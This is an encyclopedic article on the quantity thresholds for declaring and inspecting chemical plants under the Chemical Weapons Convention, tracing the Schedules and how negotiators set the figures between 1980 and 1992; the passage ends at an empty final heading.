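# Quantity thresholds for declaring and inspecting chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention

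## What the Convention bans, what it lists and what it counts

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they have. The treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997 and had 193 States Parties (states bound by it) in December 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the treaty. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, processes reports from governments and carries out inspections. Governments finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, and the OPCW's main task since then has been to keep new chemical weapons from appearing.

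That task extends to ordinary factories. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. Much of the equipment also serves both purposes, and the OPCW says chemical weapons could return if existing chemical facilities were repurposed, among other ways. Because no inspectorate could visit every chemical plant in the world, the Convention uses yearly weight thresholds to determine which civilian sites a government must report to the OPCW and which of those inspectors may routinely visit.

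### A ban by purpose

Under Article II of the Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient in making a toxic chemical) is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The weight thresholds for declaration and inspection play no part in this definition. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control.

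Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that it applies whether or not a chemical appears on any of the treaty's lists. The ban sets no numerical limit, but the quantity of a chemical must be consistent with a permitted purpose. A laboratory that tests protective suits can justify having a few grams of nerve agent but would struggle to justify several hundred kilograms.

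Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes and also a precursor of mustard gas. A plant that makes 300 kilograms of it a year for an ink company falls below the weight at which the government must report the site. If the same plant made thiodiglycol for mustard gas, the chemical would be a chemical weapon in any quantity, because the thresholds limit only what governments report and where inspectors routinely go.

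The Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but chlorine is on none of the lists in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the consolidated treaty text. Because it contains no carbon, it also falls outside the rules for unlisted organic chemicals. The treaty's industry rules therefore do not require any plant to declare its chlorine output, however large. In November 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of elected States Parties, was examining allegations that the Sudanese army had used chlorine as a weapon, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

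Article II contains one tonnage threshold. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which a State Party must close and then destroy or convert, excludes plants with a capacity below 1 tonne a year. That threshold concerns facilities from old weapons programmes. The thresholds for civilian industry are in the Verification Annex, along with the inspection rules.

### Three Schedules and a fourth category

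The lists are called Schedules. Under Article II, they name the chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures". The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says their order roughly follows commercial use.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have a history as weapons, or are closely related to ones that do, and that have little or no commercial market. One is ricin, the poison in castor beans. States Parties added four entries to Schedule 1 in 2020. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some commercial use and pose a substantial weapons risk. Its Part A lists three toxic chemicals, including the incapacitating agent BZ, which is marked with an asterisk and subject to stricter limits. Part B lists precursors, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

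The Schedules cover more chemicals than their number of entries suggests. Schedule 2 has fourteen numbered entries, but six of the precursor entries are whole families of compounds, as India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) notes in its *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. A company may need a chemist to find out whether its product is listed.

A fourth category covers plants that make no listed chemical. It is based on the discrete organic chemical (DOC), which is broadly any identifiable carbon compound, such as aspirin, other than carbon oxides, carbon sulphides and metal carbonates. A site that makes unscheduled DOCs in bulk is an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). The rules are tighter for sites making PSF chemicals, which are unscheduled DOCs that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Part IX of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical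 Weapons Convention Web Site) excludes sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives. These plants matter more for their equipment and skills than for their current output, and a UK government guide to inspections (2016) gives their versatile production capabilities as the reason for covering them.

### Where the weighing happens

Part I of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), distinguishes a plant from a plant site. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building that holds one or more production units. A plant site is the whole works under one operational control, including its offices, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. Governments declare plant sites, but many of the thresholds apply to a single plant. For Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and PSF chemicals, at least one plant on the site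 has to pass the declaration threshold. For other unscheduled DOCs, the threshold applies to the combined output of all the plants on the site, so three plants that each make 80 tonnes a year put their site over the 200-tonne threshold, with 240 tonnes.

The declaration rules also depend on what a plant does with the chemical. The Convention defines production as forming a chemical by reaction; processing as a physical step, such as formulation or purification, that does not change the chemical; and consumption as converting it into another chemical by reaction. A plant that synthesises thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, produces it, an ink maker that blends it into a product processes it, and a polymer plant that uses it up in a reaction consumes it. All three activities count for Schedule 2, but only production counts for Schedule 3, and only production by synthesis counts for OCPFs.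 An ink maker that blends two tonnes of thiodiglycol therefore comes under the declaration rule, while a cosmetics firm can blend hundreds of tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, into lotion without becoming a declared Schedule 3 site.

The period that counts also differs. A Schedule 2 site comes under the rule if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to pass it in the next one. For a Schedule 3 site, the test is whether it passed the threshold in the previous year or is expected to in the next one. For OCPFs, only the previous year counts.

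### National totals, site declarations and routine inspections

The Convention uses three instruments to monitor civilian industry. They are easy to confuse because the same chemicals are subject to all three.

Aggregate national data are the country totals that each State Party reports every year. For each Schedule 2 chemical, they cover the amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with trade broken down by partner country. For Schedule 3 chemicals, they cover production, imports and exports. Unscheduled chemicals have no such totals. The annex sets no minimum weight for reporting these data. The totals do not identify individual factories, but they allow one country's reported exports to be compared with another's reported imports. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) has separate forms for national totals and for plant sites. Since its 2022 revision, governments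 may enter Schedule 3 totals in kilotonnes, which gives some idea of the volumes.

The declaration threshold is the yearly quantity above which a government must report a plant site. The government must report most about Schedule 2 sites, less about Schedule 3 sites and least about OCPFs. Part VII of the annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a Schedule 2 declaration to give the site's name, owner and address, the activities and production capacity of each relevant plant, and the quantities and purposes of each chemical. A Schedule 3 declaration gives production only in bands, the lowest being 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest above 100,000 tonnes. For both schedules, the government also declares the activities planned for the coming year. For OCPFs, it sends a list of sites with their main activities, the approximate number of plants and a broad production band. Mixtures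 containing only a little of a scheduled chemical are generally exempt from site declarations under separate concentration rules.

Routine inspection depends on a further figure, the inspection threshold, which OPCW papers also call the verification threshold. Routine inspections take place at declared sites and are known as Article VI inspections, after the article on permitted activities. For every Schedule 2 chemical, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025). A plant site that handles four tonnes of thiodiglycol a year therefore appears in its government's declaration but does not qualify for routine inspection.

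Inspectors check that a site's activities match its declaration and that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present, in particular that nobody is making one. At Schedule 2 sites they also check that nobody has diverted the declared chemicals to weapons. A Schedule 2 inspection may last up to 96 hours and requires at least 48 hours' notice. Under Parts VIII and IX, inspections of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs may last up to 24 hours and require at least 120 hours' notice. The Technical Secretariat picks these sites by weighted random selection. Any of these inspections can last longer if the host country agrees.

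### The quantities in one table

The quantities for Schedule 1 are ceilings. Part VI of the annex, which FAS also reproduces, allows a State Party to hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and limits it to holding 1 tonne in total and acquiring 1 tonne in a year. A country that exceeds either limit breaks the treaty even if its purpose is innocent, whereas a company can pass a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 threshold without a breach as long as its government reports it. Most Schedule 1 production must take place at one government-approved "single small-scale facility", with smaller allowances for work elsewhere.

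The remaining figures come from Parts VII, VIII and IX, and Part VIII is also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Negotiators settled most of these figures in the final years of the Geneva talks, between 1988 and 1992. All quantities are per year unless the table gives another basis, and each Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF figure applies only to sites that exceed it.

| Category | What counts | Declaration | Routine inspection |
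|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, whole country | Total held at any time; total acquired in a year | Ceiling of 1 tonne on each | Inspectors check the ceiling at the single small-scale facility |
| Schedule 1, single small-scale facility | Production for permitted purposes | Any amount | Any amount, with on-site instruments |
| Schedule 1, one other facility for protective work | Production, up to a ceiling of 10 kg | Any amount | Any amount, with on-site instruments |
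| Schedule 1, other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | Production, up to a ceiling of 10 kg per facility | Above 100 g | Above 100 g, with on-site instruments |
| Schedule 1, laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Synthesis of less than 100 g per facility | None | None |
| Schedule 2A, chemical with an asterisk (BZ) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
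| Schedule 2A, other toxic chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B, precursors | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes in aggregate at the site |
| OCPF, unscheduled DOCs | Synthesis, whole site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, PSF chemicals | Synthesis of one PSF chemical at one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

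The declaration and inspection thresholds are the same for ordinary DOCs, so every site declared for them is open to inspection. A site that qualifies only because it has a PSF plant making between 30 and 200 tonnes is declared but is not subject to routine inspections.

### Challenge inspection

A weapons workshop might handle quantities below every threshold in the table, or operate in a building that no government has declared. For such cases, Article IX of the Convention allows one State Party to request a challenge inspection of another. Part I of the annex defines this as an inspection of "any facility or location" in the territory of a State Party or under its jurisdiction or control. No minimum quantity applies, and neither does the yearly limit of two routine inspections per site.

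The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), which the Director-General submitted to the Executive Council in July 2025, reports that no State Party had ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments had instead used missions that the OPCW arranged case by case in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The Secretariat still trains for challenge inspections, but at the time of the report 51 States Parties had not yet designated the points of entry through which an inspection team would arrive.

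Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection. Allegations of chemical attacks continued after the country joined the Convention in 2013. Uzumcu (2024), a former Director-General of the OPCW, recalled in a speech in Berlin that a challenge inspection should normally have followed, but no member was willing to request one. As far as press reports show, no member had requested one over Sudan by late November 2026 either. *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik on that month's Conference of the States Parties, describes some governments' requests for clarification under Article IX, a milder step than inspection, and an OPCW offer of technical help to Sudan. It mentions no request for a challenge inspection.

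## Lists of chemicals without agreed quantities, 1980 to 1988

Governments negotiated the Convention in Geneva, in a standing forum that took every decision by consensus. It was called the Committee on Disarmament until 1984 and the Conference on Disarmament from then on. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) lists 40 member states: ten Western countries, eight Socialist countries led by the Soviet Union, a "Group of 21" neutral and non-aligned countries such as Sweden, India and Brazil, and China, which belonged to no group. By the end of 1988 they had sorted the chemicals that worried them into lists, with a level of control for each list, but had agreed on almost none of the quantity thresholds.

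### The US-Soviet talks and the first mandates

The United States and the Soviet Union held bilateral talks on chemical weapons from 1976 to 1980. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 85198 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* gave the early, tentative U.S. view that a ban on lethal agents could rest on the general purpose criterion and two toxicity standards. The lower standard would separate lethal chemicals from all others, and the higher one would separate "supertoxic" chemicals from less toxic lethal ones.

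At a round of talks in July 1977, the American negotiator Adrian Fisher asked for on-site checks and for monitoring of super-toxic chemicals made for peaceful purposes, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Likhatchev, wanted each state to police itself and said that controls should not expose military or commercial secrets.

A toxicity standard misses many precursors, because an ingredient of a nerve agent need not be very poisonous itself. The delegations therefore also needed named lists. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* shows that, before the ninth round, American diplomats were asking which super-toxic chemicals belonged on a list of "important" chemicals and how to answer Soviet suggestions for a list of "important" precursors. When the round ended in April 1979, the American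 delegation reported to the State Department some progress on limits for super-toxic chemicals unrelated to chemical warfare, but little or none in key areas.

The talks stopped in 1980 as East-West relations worsened. By then, according to Bernauer, the two governments had agreed that the treaty should ban all chemical weapons instead of starting with the deadliest. They had also agreed on the idea of a single small-scale facility for super-toxic lethal chemicals.

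The Committee on Disarmament set up its own working group on 17 March 1980, at first only to define the issues. The Committee reported that year that members disagreed on whether to list agents at all, and on whether such a list should be positive, negative or illustrative. Some members thought that inspectors could check even highly industrialised countries without harming the chemical industry, while others thought that inspecting entire industries was impracticable.

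For 1982 and 1983 the Committee gave the group a wider mandate, to "elaborate" a convention. In 1984 the Committee, now renamed the Conference on Disarmament, told its negotiators to start "the full and complete process of negotiations", except for final drafting. Both mandates appear in a special report of April 1988, which the Conference on Disarmament (1988) reprinted among its documents for the year.

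### The American draft and the rolling text

The United States paper *Detailed Views of the Contents of a Chemical Weapons Ban* (1983) was a step towards a full draft treaty. It proposed that no country should hold or acquire more than one tonne of super-toxic lethal chemicals and their key precursors for protective work. For commercial chemicals that posed "a particular risk", it proposed declarations and random inspections "at an agreed level", but did not specify a tonnage.

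Vice President George Bush presented the full draft in Geneva on 18 April 1984. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, according to a chronology from FAS. A Soviet account on the Marxists Internet Archive calls it part of "the same old ploy" to block progress. The Conference nevertheless based the structure of its own joint draft that year on the American one. *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, still described the text then under negotiation as based on the American proposal.

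Diplomats called the joint draft the rolling text because they updated it after every session. Wording that everyone accepted went in without brackets. If delegations had rival versions, or if even one objected, the wording could go in square brackets, and footnotes recorded reservations. A figure in brackets was therefore not yet agreed, and empty brackets marked a place where delegations expected a figure but had not agreed on one.

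### Three tests for listing a chemical

Toxicity was the easiest test to express in numbers. The 1983 American paper defined a super-toxic lethal chemical by its median lethal dose, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. The upper limit was 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight when injected under the skin, or 2,000 milligram-minutes per cubic metre when inhaled (the concentration in the air multiplied by the minutes of exposure). For "other lethal chemicals", the upper limits were 10 milligrams per kilogram and 20,000 milligram-minutes per cubic metre.

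The United States wanted the top band to include nerve agents and mustard gas but not hydrogen cyanide. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) gives the same figures in the version of the rolling text that closed the 1988 session. According to a footnote, the figures might need slight changes to keep mustard gas in the top band. Negotiators were fitting the limit to known weapons. They planned to control known agents in this band most strictly, banning them except for small amounts for research, medicine and protection.

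The second test was whether a chemical was a key precursor. Under the rolling text, a key precursor might help determine the toxic properties of the finished agent, or take part in a reaction at the final stage of making it. A third characteristic, in brackets, was that it had minimal or no permitted use. Delegations had not settled whether a key precursor "may possess" or "possesses" these characteristics, so it was unclear whether a chemical had to meet all of them.

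In 1983 the British delegation asked other governments for production figures on a draft list of key precursors. Most delegations had expected these chemicals to have only modest civilian use, apart from two phosphorus chlorides that British plants made in tens of thousands of tonnes a year. But the United Kingdom's *Verification of Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1984) reported that British industry alone also made about 1,000 tonnes a year of dimethyl methylphosphonate, which belongs to a family of compounds used in flame retardants and pesticides. West Germany expected industrial production of a related chemical for a herbicide. If negotiators had listed only chemicals with minimal civilian use, they would have dropped chemicals very close in structure to nerve agents.

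Under a British proposal, a chemical's civilian uses would affect how it was controlled but would not exempt it. The proposal had four categories: high-risk agents, high-risk precursors, medium-risk agents and medium-risk precursors. Makers of high-risk chemicals would have to justify the civilian use and accept random on-site inspections. For medium-risk chemicals such as phosgene, governments would only exchange production data. Where one of a pair of precursors had a much smaller output than the other, the British advised monitoring that one.

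Sweden proposed a similar scheme in 1985, with three categories ranked by risk, each with its own rules on declarations, production limits and verification. Bernauer writes that the rolling text still followed this approach in principle at the end of the decade. The approach is the clearest precursor of the three Schedules.

The final treaty still organised its lists by risk but dropped the numerical toxicity limits from its criteria. The guidelines for Schedule 1, in the OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019), refer to lethal or incapacitating toxicity without giving a dose.

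### From risk categories to Schedules

By February 1989 the rolling text had three numbered Schedules and a disputed fourth list. Even the numbers of the Schedules were in brackets.

| List | Chemicals | Planned control | Quantity in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule [1] | Known agents such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, and some of their closest precursors | Ban with a small allowance; routine inspection of the single small-scale facility | 1 tonne per country |
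| Schedule [2] | Key precursors | Declaration of sites above the threshold; routine inspection of every declared site | "[ ] tonnes" a year |
| Schedule [3] | Chemicals made in large commercial quantities, such as phosgene | Declaration and monitoring of data; on-site "spot-checks" in dispute | "[30] tonnes" a year |
| Unnumbered list | Super-toxic lethal chemicals outside Schedule [1] | Declaration and routine inspection | "[10] [100] [1,000] kg" a year |

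Chemicals were still moving between the lists. The incapacitating agent BZ was in Schedule [1], although the final treaty puts it in Schedule 2. Thiodiglycol, the ink solvent and mustard precursor, was among the candidates for Schedule [2] that needed further discussion. The United Kingdom had classed phosphorus compounds called phosphites as high-risk precursors in 1984, but the rolling text put them in Schedule [3], where the planned controls were much lighter.

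The unnumbered list covered chemicals that were as poisonous as a nerve agent but that nobody had yet made into a weapon. West Germany had submitted a paper proposing such a list in January 1988. Some delegations wanted a separate fourth Schedule, while others wanted to put these chemicals in Schedule [2]. Some also thought that a chemical should be suitable as a weapon, not just toxic. The final treaty has no fourth Schedule and lists a few toxic chemicals of this kind in Part A of Schedule 2, which is largely what opponents of a separate list wanted.

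No list covered factories that could make chemical weapons but handled none of the named chemicals. West Germany argued for "ad hoc checks" in a January 1988 paper. Bernauer writes that a 1989 discussion of West German and British proposals for such factories ended without a result.

### How far controls should reach into industry

The Soviet bloc at first opposed foreign inspectors in civilian plants but wanted a complete ban on commercial production of methyl-phosphorus compounds, the family from which many nerve agents come. The ban would have reduced the need for inspections, because any commercial production would have been a violation. Western governments rejected it because they thought it would interfere too much with legitimate business. The British paper of 1984 opposed banning any substance with a legitimate civilian use and proposed monitoring production in cooperation with national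 chemical industries.

Western governments also limited the inspections they would accept. The American draft of 1984 offered an "open invitation" to inspect government and military facilities at short notice, with no right of refusal. The owner's government could refuse inspection of a private plant, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. A country whose factories all belonged to the state would have had to open every one, while most American chemical companies would have been exempt. In April 1986 the United States extended its offer to private facilities that supplied goods or services to a government. The Soviet Union continued to ask that the offer cover all private plants, including American corporations' plants abroad.

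Non-aligned countries were divided. Sweden and some others shared the Western view that the intrusiveness of inspections should depend on lists of high-risk and medium-risk chemicals, but several were very critical of inspections "anytime, anywhere". The group did agree with one argument for international inspectors, that a treaty relying on national intelligence would leave most members unable to check compliance. Only the two superpowers had satellites good enough to watch other countries, and a weapons plant looks much like any other chemical plant from above.

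Chemical companies had no seat at the Conference. They could write to its secretariat, which gave delegations the letters on request, but governments negotiated on their behalf. In 1980 West Germany submitted a paper on how inspecting current civilian production would affect the industry. The main industry concern that governments took up was the protection of trade secrets. Under the rolling text, inspectors would have access only to areas agreed in advance, company information would be kept confidential, and the host country's representatives would take the samples. Delegates had still not decided whether a government should declare exact production totals, which can reveal a company's business to its competitors, or only ranges.

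In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted systematic inspection of the destruction of stockpiles and of the single small-scale facility, but its proposals that year contained no international checks on civilian production. On 6 August 1987 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Conference that the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal. According to Bernauer, attention in Geneva then began to shift from military questions to the chemical industry. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, argues that political change in the Soviet Union did more to make the treaty's inspection system possible than the general wish for a compromise.

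### The figures on the table

The one-tonne ceiling for Schedule [1] was the number closest to being agreed. It had appeared in the American paper of 1983, and by February 1989 it was in the rolling text without brackets. Delegates still disagreed on whether it should cover all permitted work or only protective work, and the word "one" was in brackets where the text limited the capacity of the single small-scale facility. The ceiling was probably easier to settle than the other numbers because it mainly restricted governments, and few companies had any use for sarin or VX. The annual capacity below which a plant would not count as a weapons production facility was less settled, at "[1,000-2,000] kilograms" of agent.

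For civilian industry, the United Kingdom had suggested in 1984 that governments declare every company that produced or imported one tonne or more of any high-risk or medium-risk chemical. The same threshold would have applied to a rare precursor and to phosgene, even though industry used phosgene on a far larger scale.

In an informal paper of 30 March 1987, three experts, one from each political group, proposed higher and more varied thresholds for the bulk chemicals: Peroni of Brazil, Bretfeld of East Germany and Ooms of the Netherlands. They offered a choice of 50 or 500 tonnes a year for phosgene and three other poisonous industrial chemicals, and 5 or 50 tonnes for the precursors on the same list. The precursor figures may be lower because several of these chemicals can be used to make nerve agents, which kill in much smaller doses than phosgene. The rolling text had a single figure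 of 30 tonnes, in brackets, for everything in Schedule [3]. The treaty kept this figure but applied it only to production, while the draft had also applied it to processing, consumption and transfers.

The draft gave no threshold for Schedule [2], leaving the brackets empty. It also had no separate, higher threshold for inspection, so one figure would have decided both which sites a government declared and which sites inspectors routinely visited. A low figure would have meant a great many inspections, but raising it would have left more plants undeclared.

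According to footnotes in the Conference on Disarmament report, some delegations wanted thresholds to match "militarily significant quantities", meaning amounts large enough to matter in war. The text did not define this quantity, which would presumably differ from one agent to another. Others started from what inspectors could manage. The United States submitted a paper on thresholds for monitoring permitted activities in February 1988. In April, West Germany asked governments in document CD/828 how many of their facilities handled scheduled chemicals "above thresholds to be determined", so that it could estimate the number of inspections, the size of the inspectorate and the cost.

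The request was partly circular, because governments could not count their plants above a threshold that had not been set, and without a count nobody could tell how many inspectors a given threshold would require. Soviet resistance cannot fully explain the delay, because the Schedule [2] figure was still blank 18 months after Shevardnadze's speech. Chemists could rank substances by risk from their properties and known uses, but setting a tonnage threshold also required facts about factories. Governments had only begun to collect these facts, partly through the national trial inspections they agreed on in 1988.

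## Trial inspections and the final bargain, 1988 to 1992

Between 1988 and 1992 the negotiators in Geneva filled in the blanks in the rolling text. Governments held trial inspections at chemical plants and surveyed their industries. In the last months the chairman of the talks wrote a complete draft, with a figure for every threshold still open. The treaty's inspection rules resemble those tested in at least one trial. The tonnage thresholds came mostly from bargaining, and the chairman gave a technical reason for very few of them.

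### Rehearsals in chemical plants

In national trial inspections, governments staged mock inspections at plants on their own territory and reported the lessons to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Australia reported on one in April 1989 (Conference on Disarmament, 1989). France submitted a paper on its second trial for the 1990 session, and Switzerland reported on its second in October 1991. By June 1992, Spain had also tried out a challenge inspection and the Netherlands was running a workshop for potential OPCW inspectors, according to the final report of the Conference's committee on chemical weapons.

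By 1991 the hardest inspection problem was how to handle plants outside Schedule 2. The rolling text already allowed inspectors to visit plants that handled Schedule 2 chemicals above a threshold, but delegations were still working on rules for Schedule 3 plants. An appendix for unfinished work also contained some draft provisions for factories that handled no listed chemical but could have made one. Diplomats called these factories "CW-capable" or "other relevant" facilities, and their discussions about them led to the treaty's category of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

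Australia designed a trial inspection to suit both a Schedule 3 plant and an "other relevant" one. It held the trial during a workshop for government chemists at a defence research laboratory from 26 to 30 August 1991, and described it to the Conference on Disarmament in February 1992. Participants from sixteen countries in Asia and the Pacific, most of which had no seat at the Conference, watched the Australian team at work.

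Company staff began the visit with a briefing. The inspectors then had to check whether the activities they saw matched the briefing, look for anything unusual that might point to a violation, and search for undeclared scheduled chemicals. If they found one, they had to judge whether the amount was consistent with a legitimate use below the reporting threshold. Companies may lawfully hold small quantities without anyone declaring them, so an undeclared scheduled chemical is not in itself evidence of cheating.

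Australia also wanted to know whether a team could inspect a site without a "facility agreement", in which the government and the inspectorate settle the procedures for a particular site in advance. It argued that such inspections would be effective and affordable only if they were short, preferably no longer than one working day. It wanted the whole plant site to be the unit for both declaration and inspection.

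Much of this design is in the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which the chairman issued on 22 June, limited inspections of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to 24 hours and required no facility agreement unless the inspected country asked for one. Schedule 2 sites normally needed one. The draft did not adopt Australia's position on access. Inspectors at a Schedule 3 site would concentrate on the declared plants and would need the host government's agreement on how much of the rest of the site they could see.

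### Counting plants and limiting the cost

West Germany had asked other governments in April 1988 how many of their plants a treaty might cover, and answers were still arriving four years later. Australia submitted a survey of its chemical industry on 20 February 1992, the same day as its report on the trial inspection. Hungary sent data on 24 February and France on 3 March. The French delegation told the Conference on Disarmament that such figures were increasingly vital for setting up the OPCW.

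The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office has surveyed more than 3,000 companies and organisations since 1995 and identified about 150 with relevant facilities, or roughly one in twenty, according to its *Status of CWC implementation in Australia*. The survey applied the thresholds in the finished treaty, so it cannot show how many sites a lower or higher threshold would have caught.

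The plants were hard to count partly because some were outside the chemical industry. Guidance from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, names the fabric and printing industries among the users of Schedule 2 chemicals. To get a reliable count, governments had to question firms that did not think of themselves as chemical companies. Schedule 3 chemicals had far more users, because industry makes them in bulk as ingredients for other products.

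The rolling text had relied on a single figure for Schedule 2, but the June 1992 draft added a separate, higher threshold for inspection. This mattered for the budget because every site above the inspection threshold was to receive an initial visit, preferably within three years of the treaty's entry into force.

For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the draft directly limited the number of inspections a country could receive each year to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in these two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 such sites could receive at most five inspections a year, and a country with 100 sites at most eight. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites, and beyond that point a lower declaration threshold adds paperwork but no inspections. Each category also had its own line in the OPCW's yearly budget, which the member governments adopt.

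The cap probably made it easier to agree on tonnages without a full count, because a government that had underestimated the size of its industry would still know the maximum number of visits it could receive. Some of the counting came late. Austria reported on a trial identification of "capable facilities" on its territory on 4 August 1992, six weeks after the chairman had put figures for such plants into his draft. He issued a new version with the same figures six days after Austria's report.

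### The industry and its secrets

Companies had no seat at the Geneva negotiations, but chemical industry representatives declared their support for a global ban at the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, which Australia hosted in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. Their main worry was still the loss of trade secrets. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) examined how earlier agreements had dealt with this problem, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards and the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

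Confidentiality affected what governments would report and what inspectors would see more than it affected the size of the thresholds. The 1992 drafts settled the old question of whether to report exact totals or ranges by requiring exact totals for Schedule 2 sites and ranges for Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors could consult records only if they and the host government agreed that this would help. Samples could go to an outside laboratory only with the host's consent.

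The dispute over the words "plant" and "plant site" was also about secrecy. The chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, wrote in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that this apparently technical distinction had acquired "a surprising political prominence". If inspectors could go anywhere on a site, they might see processes that had nothing to do with the treaty. If governments had to declare every plant separately, the Technical Secretariat would receive a mass of fragmentary reports. Von Wagner made the site the unit for declarations and the plant the unit for inspections, which kept the lists short and confined inspectors to the relevant buildings.

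Countries with large chemical industries also gained influence over the organisation that would inspect them, because they would carry the heaviest burden under the treaty apart from countries with weapons to destroy. The draft reserved some of each region's seats on the Executive Council, as a rule, for the countries with the most significant chemical industry there. At the start of the year, most delegations had favoured a council of roughly 30 seats, but the negotiators enlarged it to 40 to fit in all the competing claims.

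### The drafts of 1992

In January 1992 the Conference told its committee to finish the treaty that year. The rolling text still had many brackets, and in March the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented his government's own complete treaty text to speed up the negotiations. Von Wagner followed on 18 May with a "working paper for the final phase of the negotiations". He turned it into a full draft convention on 22 June, and the Conference on Disarmament (1992) received a second revision on 10 August.

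The table compares the rolling text with these last two drafts. The adopted treaty has the same figures as the August draft.

| Figure | Rolling text | 22 June 1992 | 10 August 1992 and treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly capacity below which a plant is not a weapons production facility | "[one-two]" tonnes, or a limit on vessel size (January 1992) | 1 tonne | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, declaration | "[ ] tonnes" (February 1989) | 1 kg for BZ, 100 kg for other toxic chemicals, 1 tonne for precursors | Same |
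| Schedule 2, inspection | No separate figure (February 1989) | 10 kg, 1 tonne and 10 tonnes | Same |
| Schedule 3, declaration | "[30] tonnes" for production, processing, consumption or transfer (February 1989) | 30 tonnes, production only | Same |
| Schedule 3, inspection | No figure (February 1989) | 200 tonnes | Same |
| Schedule 3, lowest band for reporting production | Undecided whether to use bands (February 1989) | 30 to 100 tonnes | 30 to 200 tonnes |
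| OCPFs, declaration | No rule (February 1989) | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a PSF chemical | Same |
| OCPFs, inspection | No rule (February 1989) | 200 tonnes | Same |

Only one tonnage for civilian industry changed over the summer: the boundary between two reporting bands for Schedule 3 chemicals rose from 100 to 200 tonnes. Under the June draft, a government would have reported a site's output of a Schedule 3 chemical as 30 to 100 tonnes, 100 to 1,000 tonnes and so on. A site in the second band might or might not have passed the 200-tonne threshold for inspection. With the new boundary, the band showed whether a site had passed the threshold, as long as the site made only one Schedule 3 chemical. The change also made the bands consistent with the rules for plants making PSF chemicals, which already had a 200-tonne boundary in the June draft.

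In June von Wagner left out specific provisions on exports of scheduled chemicals to countries outside the treaty so that governments could judge each case. The second revision, in August, banned transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals to and from these countries, starting three years after entry into force. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it required the receiving government to certify that they would be used only for permitted purposes.

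In January 1992 the Conference on Disarmament still had two options for deciding which facilities were too small to count as weapons factories. The first was a limit on yearly capacity of one or two tonnes. The second was a limit on the size of the reaction vessels, with each holding no more than 100 litres and the larger ones no more than 500 litres together. Vessel size is easier to check than output because an inspector can see it on any day of the year. The June draft nevertheless used the capacity limit for this purpose and applied the vessel limits to the single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals.

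### Reasons and compromises behind the figures

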